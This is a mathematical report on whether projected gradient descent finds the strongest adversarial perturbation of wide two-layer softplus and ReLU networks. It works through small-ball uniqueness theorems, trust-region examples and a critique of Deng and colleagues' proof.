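# Can projected gradient descent find the strongest adversarial perturbation of a wide two-layer ReLU network?

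## What problem does projected gradient descent solve when it looks for an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer on it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually define "slightly" by letting the attacker add to the input x any vector δ, called the perturbation, whose Euclidean length is at most a chosen number ε. These vectors fill a ball around zero, the perturbation ball, and those of length exactly ε form its surface, the perturbation sphere. Many experiments instead use the maximum norm, which caps the change in each pixel separately. Neither norm perfectly models human perception, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but each specifies exactly which changes the attacker may make.

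The attacker wants the perturbation in the ball that does the most damage. Trying them all is infeasible in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so attackers commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the network's error upward and, whenever a step leaves the ball, returns to the nearest point in it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes PGD as a canonical method for this search. But PGD uses only the slope at the current point, so it can stop at a perturbation that does more damage than all its neighbours but much less than the worst one in the ball. Whether this happens depends on the network, and networks with a single hidden layer are simple enough for mathematicians to prove something about it.

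### The network and the two nested problems

A two-layer network takes an input x with d coordinates and computes one number:

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a hidden neuron, and m is the width. Neuron r takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector wᵣ, applies a fixed activation function σ, and adds the result to the total, weighted by aᵣ. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. The leaky ReLU, max(αz, z), has a slope α between 0 and 1 on the negative side, and the softplus, log(1 + e^z), smooths the ReLU's corner. With the ReLU, each neuron is off on one side of a hyperplane in input space and active on the other. The gradient of f jumps at this hyperplane, which is called a kink. Between kinks a ReLU network is affine, meaning its slope is constant, so any hills and valleys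 it has come from the kinks.

Ordinary training picks the weights that make a loss small on the training examples. The loss here is the squared error (y − f(x))², where y is the correct label. Adversarial training asks for more, a small loss even after the worst allowed perturbation:

minimise over the weights the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − f(x + δ))².

PGD training goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which built its training method on this min-max formula and used PGD for the maximum. The maximum over δ is the inner problem, and fitting the weights is the outer problem. When the weights are fixed, the inner problem splits into a separate search for each training example. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) could therefore study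 a single input, and its theorem is the best-known result on this report's question.

One matter of signs causes a lot of confusion. Attackers maximise the loss, while optimisation theory prefers to minimise, so Deng and colleagues put a minus sign in front:

F(δ) = −(y − f(x + δ))².

The loss is high where this adversarial objective F is low, so the global minimum of F over the ball is the strongest attack. A spurious local minimum is a local minimum of F that is not global. No small change improves the attack at such a point, although a stronger attack exists elsewhere in the ball.

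### One step by hand

A PGD step moves against the gradient of F and then projects:

δₜ₊₁ = P(δₜ − η∇F(δₜ)), where P(v) = v if ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and P(v) = εv/‖v‖ otherwise.

The step size is η. The projection P leaves a vector unchanged if it lies in the ball and otherwise shortens it to length ε. The chain rule gives ∇F = 2(y − f)∇f, where ∇f is the sum over r of the vectors aᵣσ′(wᵣ·(x + δ))wᵣ.

For example, suppose a network has two input coordinates and two ReLU neurons with weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) and output weights 1. Let x = (1, 1), y = 10 and ε = 0.5. The network outputs 3 + 4 = 7, so the loss is 9. Both neurons are active, so ∇f = (3, 4) and ∇F = 2 · 3 · (3, 4) = (18, 24). Starting from δ = 0 with η = 0.05, the gradient step gives (−0.9, −1.2). This vector has length 1.5, three times the allowed length, so the projection shrinks it to (−0.3, −0.4). At the perturbed input (0.7, 0.6),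 the network outputs 2.1 + 2.4 = 4.5, and the loss rises to 30.25.

In the next step, ∇F is (33, 44), which leads to (−1.95, −2.6). This points in the same direction as before, so the projection brings it back to (−0.3, −0.4) and PGD has stopped. This point is the strongest attack because both neurons stay on throughout this small ball, which makes f affine there. An affine function on a ball is lowest at the boundary point in the direction opposite its gradient. This argument no longer applies if a kink cuts through the ball.

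Attacks under the maximum norm usually follow the signs of the gradient's coordinates instead of the gradient itself, and Mądry and colleagues did this too. The one-step version is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The theory of two-layer networks mostly uses the Euclidean version above.

### Random weights and random starts

"Initialisation" has two meanings in this literature. Weight initialisation is the random draw of the network's weights before training. Deng and colleagues use Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme in which every coordinate of every wᵣ is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/d, and every aᵣ is plus or minus 1/√m with equal chance. The other meaning is the choice of PGD's starting perturbation, which can be zero, as in the example, or random. Deng and colleagues draw it uniformly from the interior of the ball.

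The weights determine F, and the starting point determines where the descent begins. If one run gives a poor result, an attacker can try a new starting point, which takes only more computing time and which Mądry's group did many times in its experiments, but the attacker cannot change the weights. So when a theorem holds "with high probability" over the weights, it excludes some networks, and restarting the descent does not extend the guarantee to them.

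### From the loss to the network's output

The search for minima of F can often be reduced to a search for minima or maxima of the network's output f. Suppose the label lies above the output everywhere in the ball, so y − f is positive. Then F = −(y − f)² is a strictly increasing function of f, and the two have the same local minima and the same global minimum. If y − f is negative throughout, the minima of F are the maxima of f. This case reduces to the first because flipping the signs of all the aᵣ turns f into −f, which is also a two-layer network. In both cases, the landscape question is whether a two-layer network can have several separate local minima in a ball. The factor 2(y − f) in the gradient still affects how far PGD moves in a step, but not the line it moves along.

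The condition on the sign matters. In the toy example, the output over the ball ranges from 4.5 at (−0.3, −0.4) to 9.5 at (0.3, 0.4). If the label is changed from 10 to 8 and everything else stays the same, the loss is zero along the line where f = 8 and rises on both sides of it, to 12.25 at the first point and 2.25 at the second. Both points are now local minima of F, and the one at (0.3, 0.4) is spurious. PGD from zero still reaches the stronger attack, but from (0.18, 0.24), with the same step size, it reaches the spurious minimum in one step and stays there. The squared loss alone creates this spurious minimum, since f is affine on the whole ball and has no kinks there.

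Deng and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They require |y − f| to stay above some positive constant on the whole ball, which prevents y − f from changing sign because f is continuous. They argue that an untrained network's output should be far from the label and that moving within a small ball cannot change it much. That is plausible early in training but less so later, when fitting the data drives y − f towards zero. For a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to f is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is 0 or 1. Its sign never changes on the ball because p is strictly between 0 and 1.

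### Where the descent stops

A stationary point is a perturbation that a PGD step leaves unchanged. Inside the ball, the projection does nothing for small steps, so PGD stops only where ∇F is zero. On the sphere, PGD can also stop where the gradient is far from zero, because the step points straight out of the ball and the projection undoes it, as in the second step of the example. *A note on stationarity in constrained optimization* (Pauwels, 2024) gives the general rule that, for any closed constraint set, −∇F must lie in the set's normal cone, the directions that lead away from the set without any sideways component. For a point δ on the sphere, these directions are the non-negative multiples of δ, so −∇F must point straight outward or be zero.

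If the attacker searches only the sphere, a point also counts as stationary when the descent direction points straight inward, because the normal directions of the sphere at δ are all the multiples of δ, including negative ones. In the earlier example with y = 10, PGD might be at (0.3, 0.4), the weakest perturbation in the ball, with loss 0.25. There ∇F = (3, 4), and a step with η = 0.05 leads to (0.15, 0.2). This point is inside the ball, so projection onto the ball does not change it, and one more step takes PGD to (−0.3, −0.4), the strongest attack. Projection onto the sphere would rescale (0.15, 0.2) to length 0.5, returning the search to (0.3, 0.4) after every step.

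*On Local Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Unit-Modulus Least Squares* (Vu, Raich and Fu, 2022) gives the exact condition for a point to stay fixed under projected gradient descent for least squares on the unit sphere, and the same condition applies here. If the gradient at a perturbation δ on the sphere equals γδ, a step of size η moves δ to (1 − ηγ)δ, and projecting back onto the sphere returns δ whenever 1 − ηγ is positive. When the descent direction points inward, γ is positive, so δ stays fixed if η is less than 1/γ.

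Deng and colleagues define PGD with projection onto the ball, but in their proof sketch they call every point on the sphere where the gradient is parallel to the normal a fixed point of PGD. With projection onto the ball, this is true only where the descent step points outward. The choice between ball and sphere also changes which points count as local minima. Even if F has its lowest point inside the ball, it has a minimum on the sphere, and that point need not be a local minimum over the ball.

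*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes measuring how close PGD is to stopping by the largest first-order gain in loss that any move within the allowed set could still bring. For the Euclidean ball, this is ε‖∇F‖ + δ·∇F, which is zero exactly at the stationary points. In the example with y = 10, it is 0 at the strongest attack and 5 at the weakest. But with y = 8, it is also 0 at the spurious minimum. The paper treats a smaller value as a sign of a better solution to the inner problem, but the value shows only how close the search is to converging, not how strong an attack it has found.

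General theory adds little. Pauwels proves that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and the step size is below 1/L, every accumulation point of PGD's iterates is stationary. A softplus network satisfies the gradient condition, but a ReLU network violates it at every kink where the gradient jumps. Even for softplus, the theorem does not guarantee that PGD reaches the global minimum.

### What a missed minimum costs

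Any perturbation PGD finds lies in the ball, so the loss it reports is a lower bound on the worst loss there. A search that misses the global minimum of F can therefore only make the network look more robust than it is. In the example with y = 8, an evaluator with the unlucky starting point would report a worst-case loss of 2.25 when the true value is 12.25. Zhao writes that when an attack fails, the network may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. A certificate, meaning a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, would establish that the network is robust, but certificates are often too conservative to apply.

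People have drawn the wrong conclusion from failed attacks. Some defences make a network's gradients uninformative, which is called gradient masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that this can defeat optimisation-based attacks without removing any adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) gives the same warning and describes much of the reported progress against attackers with full access to the model as illusory. Gradient masking is a different problem from a spurious minimum, but an evaluator who sees only that the attack failed cannot tell which one caused the failure.

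If PGD misses the minimum during adversarial training, the outer problem also fits the weights to weaker examples than the formula calls for. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes networks trained from scratch with FGSM instead of PGD that lose almost all their robustness to stronger attacks, which is called catastrophic overfitting. But FGSM is weak because it takes only one step, so this is evidence about weak training examples in general and only indirectly about PGD stuck in a spurious minimum.

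## When is there only one local minimum in the perturbation ball?

If F has a spurious minimum, it slopes down towards two different places in the same ball. Somewhere between them the gradient must reverse direction or vanish, and a small enough ball is too narrow for this to happen. This gives a simple condition under which PGD finds the global minimum from every starting point. Here F can be any differentiable function, not just one defined by a neural network.

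### The small-ball theorem

Suppose the gradient of F is L-Lipschitz on the ball, which means that it changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇F(δ) − ∇F(δ′)‖ ≤ L‖δ − δ′‖.

Suppose also that the gradient has length at least g > 0 everywhere in the ball. If εL < g, then F has exactly one local minimum in the ball. This minimum is global and lies on the sphere, and PGD has no other stationary point.

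The proof is short. The gradient is never zero, so no interior point is stationary. But F is continuous and must have a lowest point somewhere in the ball, so that point lies on the sphere. There, as at every stationary point on the sphere, −∇F points straight outward. This means that δ satisfies

δ = T(δ), where T(δ) = −ε∇F(δ)/‖∇F(δ)‖.

It remains to show that only one point can satisfy this equation. Take any two perturbations δ and δ′ in the ball. Both gradients have length at least g, so shortening them to length exactly g is the same as projecting them onto a ball of radius g, and such a projection never moves two vectors further apart. The shortened gradients therefore still differ by at most L‖δ − δ′‖. T gives them length ε instead of g, which multiplies the difference by ε/g:

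‖T(δ) − T(δ′)‖ ≤ (εL/g)‖δ − δ′‖.

Since εL/g is below 1, T is a contraction, so it brings any two distinct points closer together. If δ and δ′ both solve the equation, T leaves both where they are and the distance between them doesn't shrink, so they must be the same point.

We can also see this geometrically. A level set of F, meaning the points where F has a given value, has a radius of curvature of at least g/L. When g/L exceeds ε, the level sets curve less than the ball's surface, so the lowest one that meets the ball touches it at a single point. Balashov, Polyak and Tremba (2019) use the same comparison of curvatures in *Gradient Projection and Conditional Gradient Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Minimization* to prove that a related method converges quickly.

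The sphere also has one critical point where the descent direction points straight inward. Applying the theorem to −F shows that there is exactly one, and that it is the global maximum of F. Second derivatives confirm this. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of F, and move away from a critical point δ along the sphere in a unit direction v. The second derivative of F along this path is

v·Hv − (δ·∇F)/ε².

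The Lipschitz condition keeps v·Hv between −L and L. At the minimum, δ·∇F equals −ε‖∇F‖, so the expression is at least g/ε − L, which is positive. At the only other critical point, where δ·∇F equals +ε‖∇F‖, the expression is at most L − g/ε, so F curves downward in every direction along the sphere.

A lower bound g on the whole ball is awkward to check, but the gradient at the centre is enough to get one. Moving a distance of at most ε can shorten the gradient by at most εL, so g = ‖∇F(0)‖ − εL is a valid lower bound if it is positive. The condition εL < g then becomes

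ε < ‖∇F(0)‖/(2L).

Polyak (2001), in *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization*, proved the theorem in this form, with the same constant 2. He derived uniqueness from a broader result, that the image of a small enough ball under a smooth map with several outputs is convex if the map's derivative at the centre is onto. He used the contraction estimate only to prove that an algorithm converges, but it also implies uniqueness without the broader result. *Local programming*, a companion paper from the same year, covers problems with further constraints, which also behave like convex problems in a small enough ball around a regular point.

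### Convergence from every starting point

Polyak's algorithm repeats δₜ₊₁ = T(δₜ). Each step starts from the centre of the ball and moves a distance ε against the latest gradient. This multiplies the error by at most εL/(‖∇F(0)‖ − εL), which is 1/3 at half the permitted radius and approaches 1 at the full radius. PGD steps from the current point instead, and comes close to Polyak's rule only when its step size is very large.

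For PGD with a step size η of at most 1/L, convergence follows from a descent argument. Write s for the move δₜ₊₁ − δₜ. Because δₜ₊₁ is the point of the ball nearest to δₜ − η∇F(δₜ), the move satisfies ∇F(δₜ)·s ≤ −‖s‖²/η. The Lipschitz condition limits the error of this linear prediction to L‖s‖²/2. Together they give

F(δₜ₊₁) ≤ F(δₜ) − (1/η − L/2)‖s‖².

With η ≤ 1/L, each step s lowers F by at least L‖s‖²/2. Since F is bounded below on the ball, the steps shrink to zero and, as in Pauwels's theorem, the iterates can accumulate only at stationary points. Under the small-ball condition there is only one stationary point, so PGD converges to it from any start, even the global maximum of F.

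PGD also converges fast near the minimum. Before projection, a step increases the distance between two points by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. The step lands about η‖∇F‖ outside the sphere, and projecting back multiplies distances by about ε/(ε + η‖∇F‖). At half of Polyak's radius with η = 1/L, the product of these factors is at most 1/2, so the error eventually falls by about half or more at every step.

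Balashov and colleagues prove that a search that stays on the sphere converges to the set of stationary points if the step size is also below ε divided by the largest gradient length. That set now includes the maximum. But F never rises during the search, so a search that starts anywhere other than the maximum cannot approach it and must converge to the minimum.

For an adversarial attack, applying the theorem to the network's output f instead of F often guarantees a single minimum at larger radii. In the earlier example with label 10, f(x + δ) = 7 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ near the input, so F = −(3 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂)². At the centre the gradient of F has length 30, and L is 50. Polyak's bound therefore guarantees a single minimum only for ε below 0.3, although PGD succeeded at 0.5. The output f is affine, so its gradient is constant and the theorem covers every radius on which both neurons stay active. For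 ε below 0.6, the output also stays below the label, so F increases with f and the two have the same local minima. Using f also separates the network's curvature from the curvature added by squaring the error. For wide random networks, the condition then depends on the length of ∇f relative to its rate of change, but the theorem does not cover balls with ReLU kinks.

### Two examples in the plane

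Quadratic functions show how much of the theorem survives beyond Polyak's radius. Take

F(δ) = b·δ + ½ δ·Hδ, with b = (1, 0) and H = diag(1, −1).

F curves upward along the first axis and downward along the second. The gradient at zero has length 1 and L = 1, so the theorem applies for ε below 0.5. On the circle of radius ε, write δ = ε(c, s) with c² + s² = 1. Then

F = εc + ε²c² − ε²/2.

For ε up to 0.5, this expression increases with c from −1 to 1, so the only minimum is at (−ε, 0). Just above 0.5, the expression is lowest at c = −1/(2ε), which gives two minima, at (−0.5, ±√(ε² − 0.25)). The constant 2 in Polyak's bound is therefore sharp, meaning that no larger radius that depends only on ‖∇F(0)‖ and L can guarantee a unique minimum. *Convexity of a Small Ball Under Quadratic Map* (Dymarsky, 2014) and *On Local Convexity of Quadratic Transformations* (2014) improve Polyak's radius for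 quadratic maps, but their gains matter for maps with several outputs.

The two minima are equally low, so neither is spurious, but PGD started from zero doesn't reach either of them. It moves along the first axis, where the second coordinate of the gradient is zero, and for ε = 0.8 it stops at (−0.8, 0), where F = −0.48, compared with −0.57 at the two minima. The stopping point is a saddle because F decreases on either side of it along the circle. PGD avoids it from almost any random start.

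Changing b to (1, 0.01) makes one of the minima spurious. At ε = 0.8, its value is about 0.0125 higher than the other's. The change also lets PGD started from zero reach the lower minimum, because the first step now has a component along the second axis. For any ε above 0.5, a small enough change of this kind produces a spurious minimum, so spurious minima can appear as soon as ε exceeds the theorem's limit.

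Now swap the signs and take H = diag(−1, 1), with b = (1, 0) again. On the circle,

F = εc − ε²c² + ε²/2.

The global minimum is at (−ε, 0) for every radius ε. When ε exceeds 0.5, the opposite point (ε, 0) becomes a second local minimum on the circle. For ε between 0.5 and 1, this point is not a local minimum in the ball, because the gradient there is (1 − ε, 0) and the descent direction points inward. PGD with projection onto the ball therefore leaves the point and still reaches the global minimum from every start. So global convergence does not require the sphere to have only one local minimum.

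Once ε exceeds 1, the descent direction at (ε, 0) points outward and PGD can get stuck there. At ε = 1.5, F is 0.375 at this spurious minimum and −2.625 at the global one. If the starting point's first coordinate is above 1, each step with η ≤ 1 increases that coordinate or turns the point towards (1.5, 0), and PGD ends at the spurious minimum. If it is below 1, PGD ends at the global minimum, (−1.5, 0). PGD from zero therefore succeeds, while PGD from a point drawn uniformly from the disc fails with probability about 11%.

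That probability falls quickly with dimension if F curves upward along every added coordinate, as it does along the second. The starting points that fail lie in a cap that fits inside a ball of radius 1.12, while the whole perturbation ball has radius 1.5. In 100 dimensions, the cap therefore holds less than a trillionth of the perturbation ball's volume. So a spurious minimum can exist even though descent from a random start almost never ends there. This calculation assumes that F curves downward in only one direction.

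Both matrices have curvature as high as +L in one direction and as low as −L in another, which is the worst case for a search on the sphere. Adding a multiple of ‖δ‖² to F changes it only by a constant on the sphere, so it cannot create or remove a minimum there. The right multiple centres the curvatures around zero. If all eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix lie between h₋ and h₊ throughout the ball, the theorem then gives a single local minimum on the sphere whenever

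ε < ‖∇F(0)‖/(h₊ − h₋).

This bound is never worse than Polyak's, because h₊ − h₋ is at most 2L. In the attack with label 10, the curvatures are −50 and 0, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 0.6. That is exactly the radius at which the output can reach the label and a second minimum appears.

### Quadratics in any dimension

Optimisation researchers call minimising a quadratic over a ball the trust-region subproblem, and have studied it for decades. It arises when an algorithm approximates a complicated function by a quadratic and uses the approximation only within a certain distance of the current point. The problem can be solved in polynomial time even when the quadratic curves downward in many directions, and a simple test identifies a global minimum. Let h₁ be the smallest eigenvalue of H. A stationary point δ on the sphere is a global minimum exactly when ‖∇F(δ)‖/ε is at least −h₁.

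In the second planar example with ε = 1.5, h₁ = −1, so the ratio ‖∇F‖/ε must be at least 1. The spurious minimum fails this test with a ratio of 1/3, and the global minimum passes with 5/3. Under the small-ball condition, every stationary point passes because ‖∇F‖/ε > L ≥ −h₁.

Martínez proved in 1994 that a quadratic has at most one non-global local minimum on a ball, whatever the dimension. Song, Xia and Zheng (2022) note in *On Globally Solving Nonconvex Trust Region Subproblem via Projected Gradient Method* that this minimum has the second-lowest value among all stationary points. They also give a family of quadratics in which its value comes arbitrarily close to the global minimum while the two points stay far apart. For these quadratics, stopping at the non-global minimum would be a problem for anyone who needs the exact minimiser, but would make almost no difference to an attacker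 who cares only about the loss.

Which starting point works depends on the linear term b. Beck and Vaisbourd, in *Globally Solving the Trust Region Subproblem Using Simple First-Order Methods* (2018), distinguish two cases:

- In the easy case, b has a component along some direction of lowest curvature, meaning an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h₁. PGD from zero converges to the global minimum.
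- In the hard case, b has no such component. If b is not zero, PGD from a random point in the ball converges to a global minimum with probability 1.

The proof for the easy case tracks the sign of each coordinate of δ. In axes along the eigenvectors of H, the descent direction in coordinate i is −bᵢ − hᵢδᵢ. If hᵢ is zero or negative and δᵢ is zero or has the opposite sign to bᵢ, then each term of the descent direction is also zero or opposite in sign to bᵢ. A step therefore preserves this sign pattern, and so does projection, which only rescales the vector. PGD starts from zero, which fits the pattern, so every later iterate fits it too. A stationary point satisfies (h₁ + λ)δ₁ = −b₁, where λ is ‖∇F‖/ε on the sphere and zero inside the ball. If b₁ is not zero, the pattern requires δ₁ to have the opposite sign, so h₁ + λ is positive and the point passes the test for a global minimum.

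This argument fails in the hard case because b₁ = 0, so PGD started from zero never gains a component along the lowest-curvature direction. The first planar example is a hard case. A random start almost surely has a component along this direction, and Beck and Vaisbourd show that PGD then cannot shrink it to zero while converging to a point that is not a global minimum. They suggest running PGD once from zero and once from a random point and keeping the better result, because checking for the hard case would require the eigenvectors of H. Randomly generated quadratics fall into the hard case with probability zero.

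Beck and Vaisbourd also tried 30 random easy-case problems with 1,000 variables, starting from zero each time. PGD with a constant step size needed 135 iterations on average to come within 10⁻⁶ of the optimal value, and 726 to come within 10⁻¹⁴. Getting very close to the global minimum can therefore take many more steps than getting a rough answer.

A random start alone is not safe in the easy case, as the 11% failure rate in the second planar example shows. Song and colleagues found that it can fail even when no spurious minimum exists. Their example on the unit disc is

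F(δ) = −6.5δ₁² + 6.5δ₂² − (250/169)δ₁ + (3456/169)δ₂.

From 200 random starts, every PGD run ended either at the global minimum near (0.687, −0.726), where F is about −15.5, or at the saddle (−5/13, −12/13), where F is about −13.7. The starting points that led to the saddle filled a region of positive area. PGD can get stuck at this saddle, though gradient methods usually escape saddles, because the second derivative along the circle is exactly zero there. F levels off at the saddle and then keeps falling, so PGD approaches from the uphill side, slows down and never gets past.

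In this example, PGD fails from many starting points even though the disc contains only one local minimum. The small-ball theorem guarantees success because it proves something stronger, that the ball contains only one stationary point. The theorem does not cover this disc, since Polyak's bound gives a radius of 0.79 and the disc has radius 1. A slight change to the coefficients either removes the point where PGD stops or turns it into a spurious local minimum with an ordinary saddle beside it.

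For quadratics, Song and colleagues can remove the bad stopping points. They add a second vector y with as many coordinates as δ and minimise F(δ) + ½ y·Hy over the ball ‖δ‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ ε². The lowest value stays the same, every local minimum of the enlarged problem is global, and PGD from a random start converges to a global minimum with probability 1. In the second planar example with ε = 1.5, the point (1.5, 0) is no longer a local minimum, because moving along the first coordinate of y lowers the new objective. A closed formula then recovers the best δ. For the version in which δ must stay on the sphere, *Solving Trust Region Subproblems Using Riemannian Optimization* (Mor and Avron, 2020) gives another family of globally convergent methods, which need only minimal information about the eigenvalues of H. Both approaches require H to be constant over the ball, but the second derivatives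 of a softplus network change from point to point.

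## What has been proved for wide two-layer networks with random weights?

To apply the small-ball theorem to a network, we need to know how long its gradient is and how fast the gradient changes. For an untrained network, we can get both from probability theory. The weights are independent random numbers, so the gradient is a sum of m independent terms, which behaves predictably when m is large. Deng and colleagues prove their theorem for this case. Their proof follows PGD step by step instead of using a small-ball argument, but its bounds imply more than the theorem states.

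### The theorem

The theorem covers softplus networks with Xavier weights and the squared loss. PGD starts from a uniformly random point in the ball, and |y − f| stays between two positive constants there. Suppose also that

- the width m is at least of order d^(5/2),
- the radius ε is below a threshold of order 1/(log m)²,
- the step size η is below ε² and below a threshold of order 1/(log m)².

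Then, with high probability, PGD needs at most order 1/η² steps to reach a point on the sphere within order √η of a local minimum of F. The paper does not compute the constant factors in these bounds.

The network is over-parameterised relative to the input dimension, not the number of training examples. Deng and colleagues point out that this requires much less width than theorems about training very wide networks, where m must exceed a power of the sample size. But those theorems describe how the weights change during training, while this result concerns fixed weights and a single input.

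For example, a 28-by-28-pixel image has d = 784, and 784^(5/2) is about 17 million neurons. The natural logarithm of 17 million is 16.7, so ε must be below about 0.004 and η below about 0.00001. The bound on the number of steps is then about 6 billion. These figures ignore the unknown constants, so the true values could be much larger or smaller.

The theorem's guarantee on the distance is useful only when η is far below ε². If η is close to ε², then √η is close to ε, and any two points on the sphere are already within 2ε of each other. The proof also needs √η/ε and η/ε⁴ to be small, which are stricter conditions that the theorem does not list. With η = ε⁴, PGD ends within order ε² of a local minimum, which is close compared with the radius, but the bound on the number of steps grows to 1/ε⁸, or more than 10¹⁹ for the image.

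### Bounds on the gradient and the curvature

The proof starts from the gradient ∇f, the sum of the vectors aᵣσ′(wᵣ·(x + δ))wᵣ, and from the matrix of second derivatives,

∇²f = Σᵣ aᵣ σ″(wᵣ·(x + δ)) wᵣwᵣᵀ.

For softplus, σ′ lies between 0 and 1 and σ″ is at most 1/4. Deng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the length of ∇f is at least a positive constant everywhere in the ball and at most of order √(log d). They also bound the curvature, meaning the largest absolute eigenvalue of ∇²f, by a constant times log m.

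The proof first bounds the gradient at the centre of the ball. It then uses chaining, a technique that bounds a random function at all points of a set at once, to show that the gradient changes little across the ball. The logarithms arise because the proof allows the longest weight vectors to have length of order √(log m), and a neuron's contribution to the curvature grows with the square of its weight vector's length. This allowance is loose in high dimensions. With d = 784 and m = 17 million neurons, the longest weight vector has length about 1.14, whereas √(log m) is about 4.

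The proof uses the width condition at the centre of the ball, where it compares the gradient with a Gaussian vector using a version of the central limit theorem with an explicit error term. That error is d^(1/4) times a sum of m third moments, each of which is at least (d/m)^(3/2). The total is at least d^(7/4)/√m, which is small only if m is well above d^(7/2). So this step does not seem to justify the stated width of d^(5/2). For the image, d^(5/2) is about 17 million neurons and d^(7/2) is about 13 billion.

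The conclusion still holds, because a more direct argument works at almost any width. Each weight vector has a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. For Gaussian weights these parts are independent, and σ′(wᵣ·x) depends only on the part along x. Once we fix the values wᵣ·x, the perpendicular part of the gradient is a sum of independent Gaussian vectors with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. In high dimensions, its squared length is close to the average of σ′(wᵣ·x)² over the neurons. Since σ′(wᵣ·x) averages about 1/2 and never exceeds 1, the average of its square lies between about 1/4 and 1/2. The gradient at the centre therefore has a length between about 0.5 and 0.7 for any input, unless the network has very few neurons.

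### Following the descent

Deng and colleagues use these bounds to analyze PGD's path through the ball. While PGD stays in the interior, the norm of F's gradient is bounded away from zero, so each step lowers F by at least order η. Since F is bounded, PGD cannot stay in the interior forever.

On the sphere, the gradient has a radial part, which the projection cancels, and a tangential part, which moves the point along the sphere. A PGD step matches a step along the tangential part up to an error of order η²/ε, caused by the sphere's curvature. If the tangential part has length at least √η, the step lowers F by at least order η². This holds only if the projection error is small compared with the move, which requires η to be below order ε². The ε² in the theorem comes from this requirement. Because the total decrease in F is bounded, the tangential part must drop below √η within order 1/η²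 steps.

A small tangential part means that PGD is near a stationary point of the sphere, which could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. To rule out saddles, the proof uses the Lagrangian Hessian,

Ξ = ∇²F − (δ·∇F/ε²) I,

where I is the identity matrix. For a unit vector v tangent to the sphere, v·Ξv is the second derivative of F along the great circle in direction v, the same expression as in the small-ball argument. Near a stationary point of the sphere, the gradient is almost parallel to δ, so the second term has size about ‖∇F‖/ε. The first term is at most of order log m. When ε is below order 1/log m, the second term dominates and F curves the same way in every direction along the sphere. It curves upward where the descent direction points outward and downward where it points inward, so every stationary point is a strict minimum or a strict maximum. In places the paper's formulas have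 the signs of the loss instead of F, but the argument is the same with consistent signs.

It remains to show that PGD does not end up near a maximum. Suppose a step from δ leaves the ball and the projection puts it at p on the sphere. The step ended further from the centre than it began, so p makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the step direction, −∇F(δ). But near a maximum, p points almost exactly along +∇F(p), so the gradients at δ and p would differ by nearly 90 degrees or more. This is impossible because Deng and colleagues choose ε small enough that no two gradients differ by more than 45 degrees. The argument works for every starting point inside the ball, so the random start in the theorem is unnecessary here.

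Once PGD is near a minimum, upward curvature pulls it closer. If D is the squared distance to the minimum and γ measures the curvature, the proof shows that a step changes D to at most

(1 − γη)D + 9η².

This bound stops improving when D is about 9η/γ, which explains the distance of order √η in the theorem. To get closer, Deng and colleagues shrink the step size over time. If the step size after s further steps is proportional to 1/(s + z), for a large enough constant z, then D also shrinks like 1/(s + z).

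The remaining distance is an artifact of the proof, which includes a projection error at every step, even at the minimum, where PGD does not move. As the small-ball argument showed, PGD with a constant step size converges to the minimum itself when that is the only stationary point.

### Is the local minimum the global one?

The main theorem does not show whether the local minimum that PGD finds is the strongest attack. Deng and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, under the same assumptions, there is a threshold for ε below which the sphere has only one local minimum with high probability, so that minimum is the strongest attack. They do not say how this threshold depends on m or d.

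The proof uses the fact that the gradients in the ball become nearly parallel as ε shrinks. At a minimum on the sphere, δ points in the direction of −∇F, so all the minima lie close together, in a region where Ξ is positive definite and F therefore curves upward along the sphere. If there were two minima, F would have to rise and then fall along any path on the sphere between them, so the path would have a highest point. The paper concludes that this contradicts the upward curvature.

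The contradiction requires the highest point to lie inside the region where Ξ is positive definite, but an arbitrary path could leave that region. The path must also follow a great circle, because v·Ξv is the second derivative only along great circles. On any other path, bending adds another term. The proof therefore needs a region that contains the shortest arc between any two minima, and the paper does not show that its region has this property.

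The gap is easy to close. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the two minima, and let c > 0 be the smallest cosine of the angle between any two gradients in the ball. Every point on the shorter arc between the minima has the form

δ = αδ₁ + βδ₂, with α, β ≥ 0 and α + β ≥ 1.

The vector −∇F(δ) has a cosine of at least c with both δ₁ and δ₂, since those point along −∇F at the two minima, so it also has a cosine of at least c with δ. If ε is small enough, this makes Ξ positive definite along the whole arc, so the slope of F along the arc keeps increasing. But the slope must be zero at both ends because both are minima, which is a contradiction, so there can be only one minimum.

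### An explicit threshold

The small-ball theorem gives the same conclusion more directly, together with a formula for the threshold. The paper does not make this derivation, but its bounds contain everything needed. Let B be the lower bound on the length of ∇f and M log m the upper bound on the curvature. If

ε < B/(M log m),

then f has exactly one local minimum and one local maximum in the ball, both on the sphere. By assumption y − f does not change sign, so F has the same minima as either f or −f. The ball therefore contains exactly one stationary point of F, which is the strongest attack. PGD converges to it from every starting point, for any constant step size below a bound of order 1/log m.

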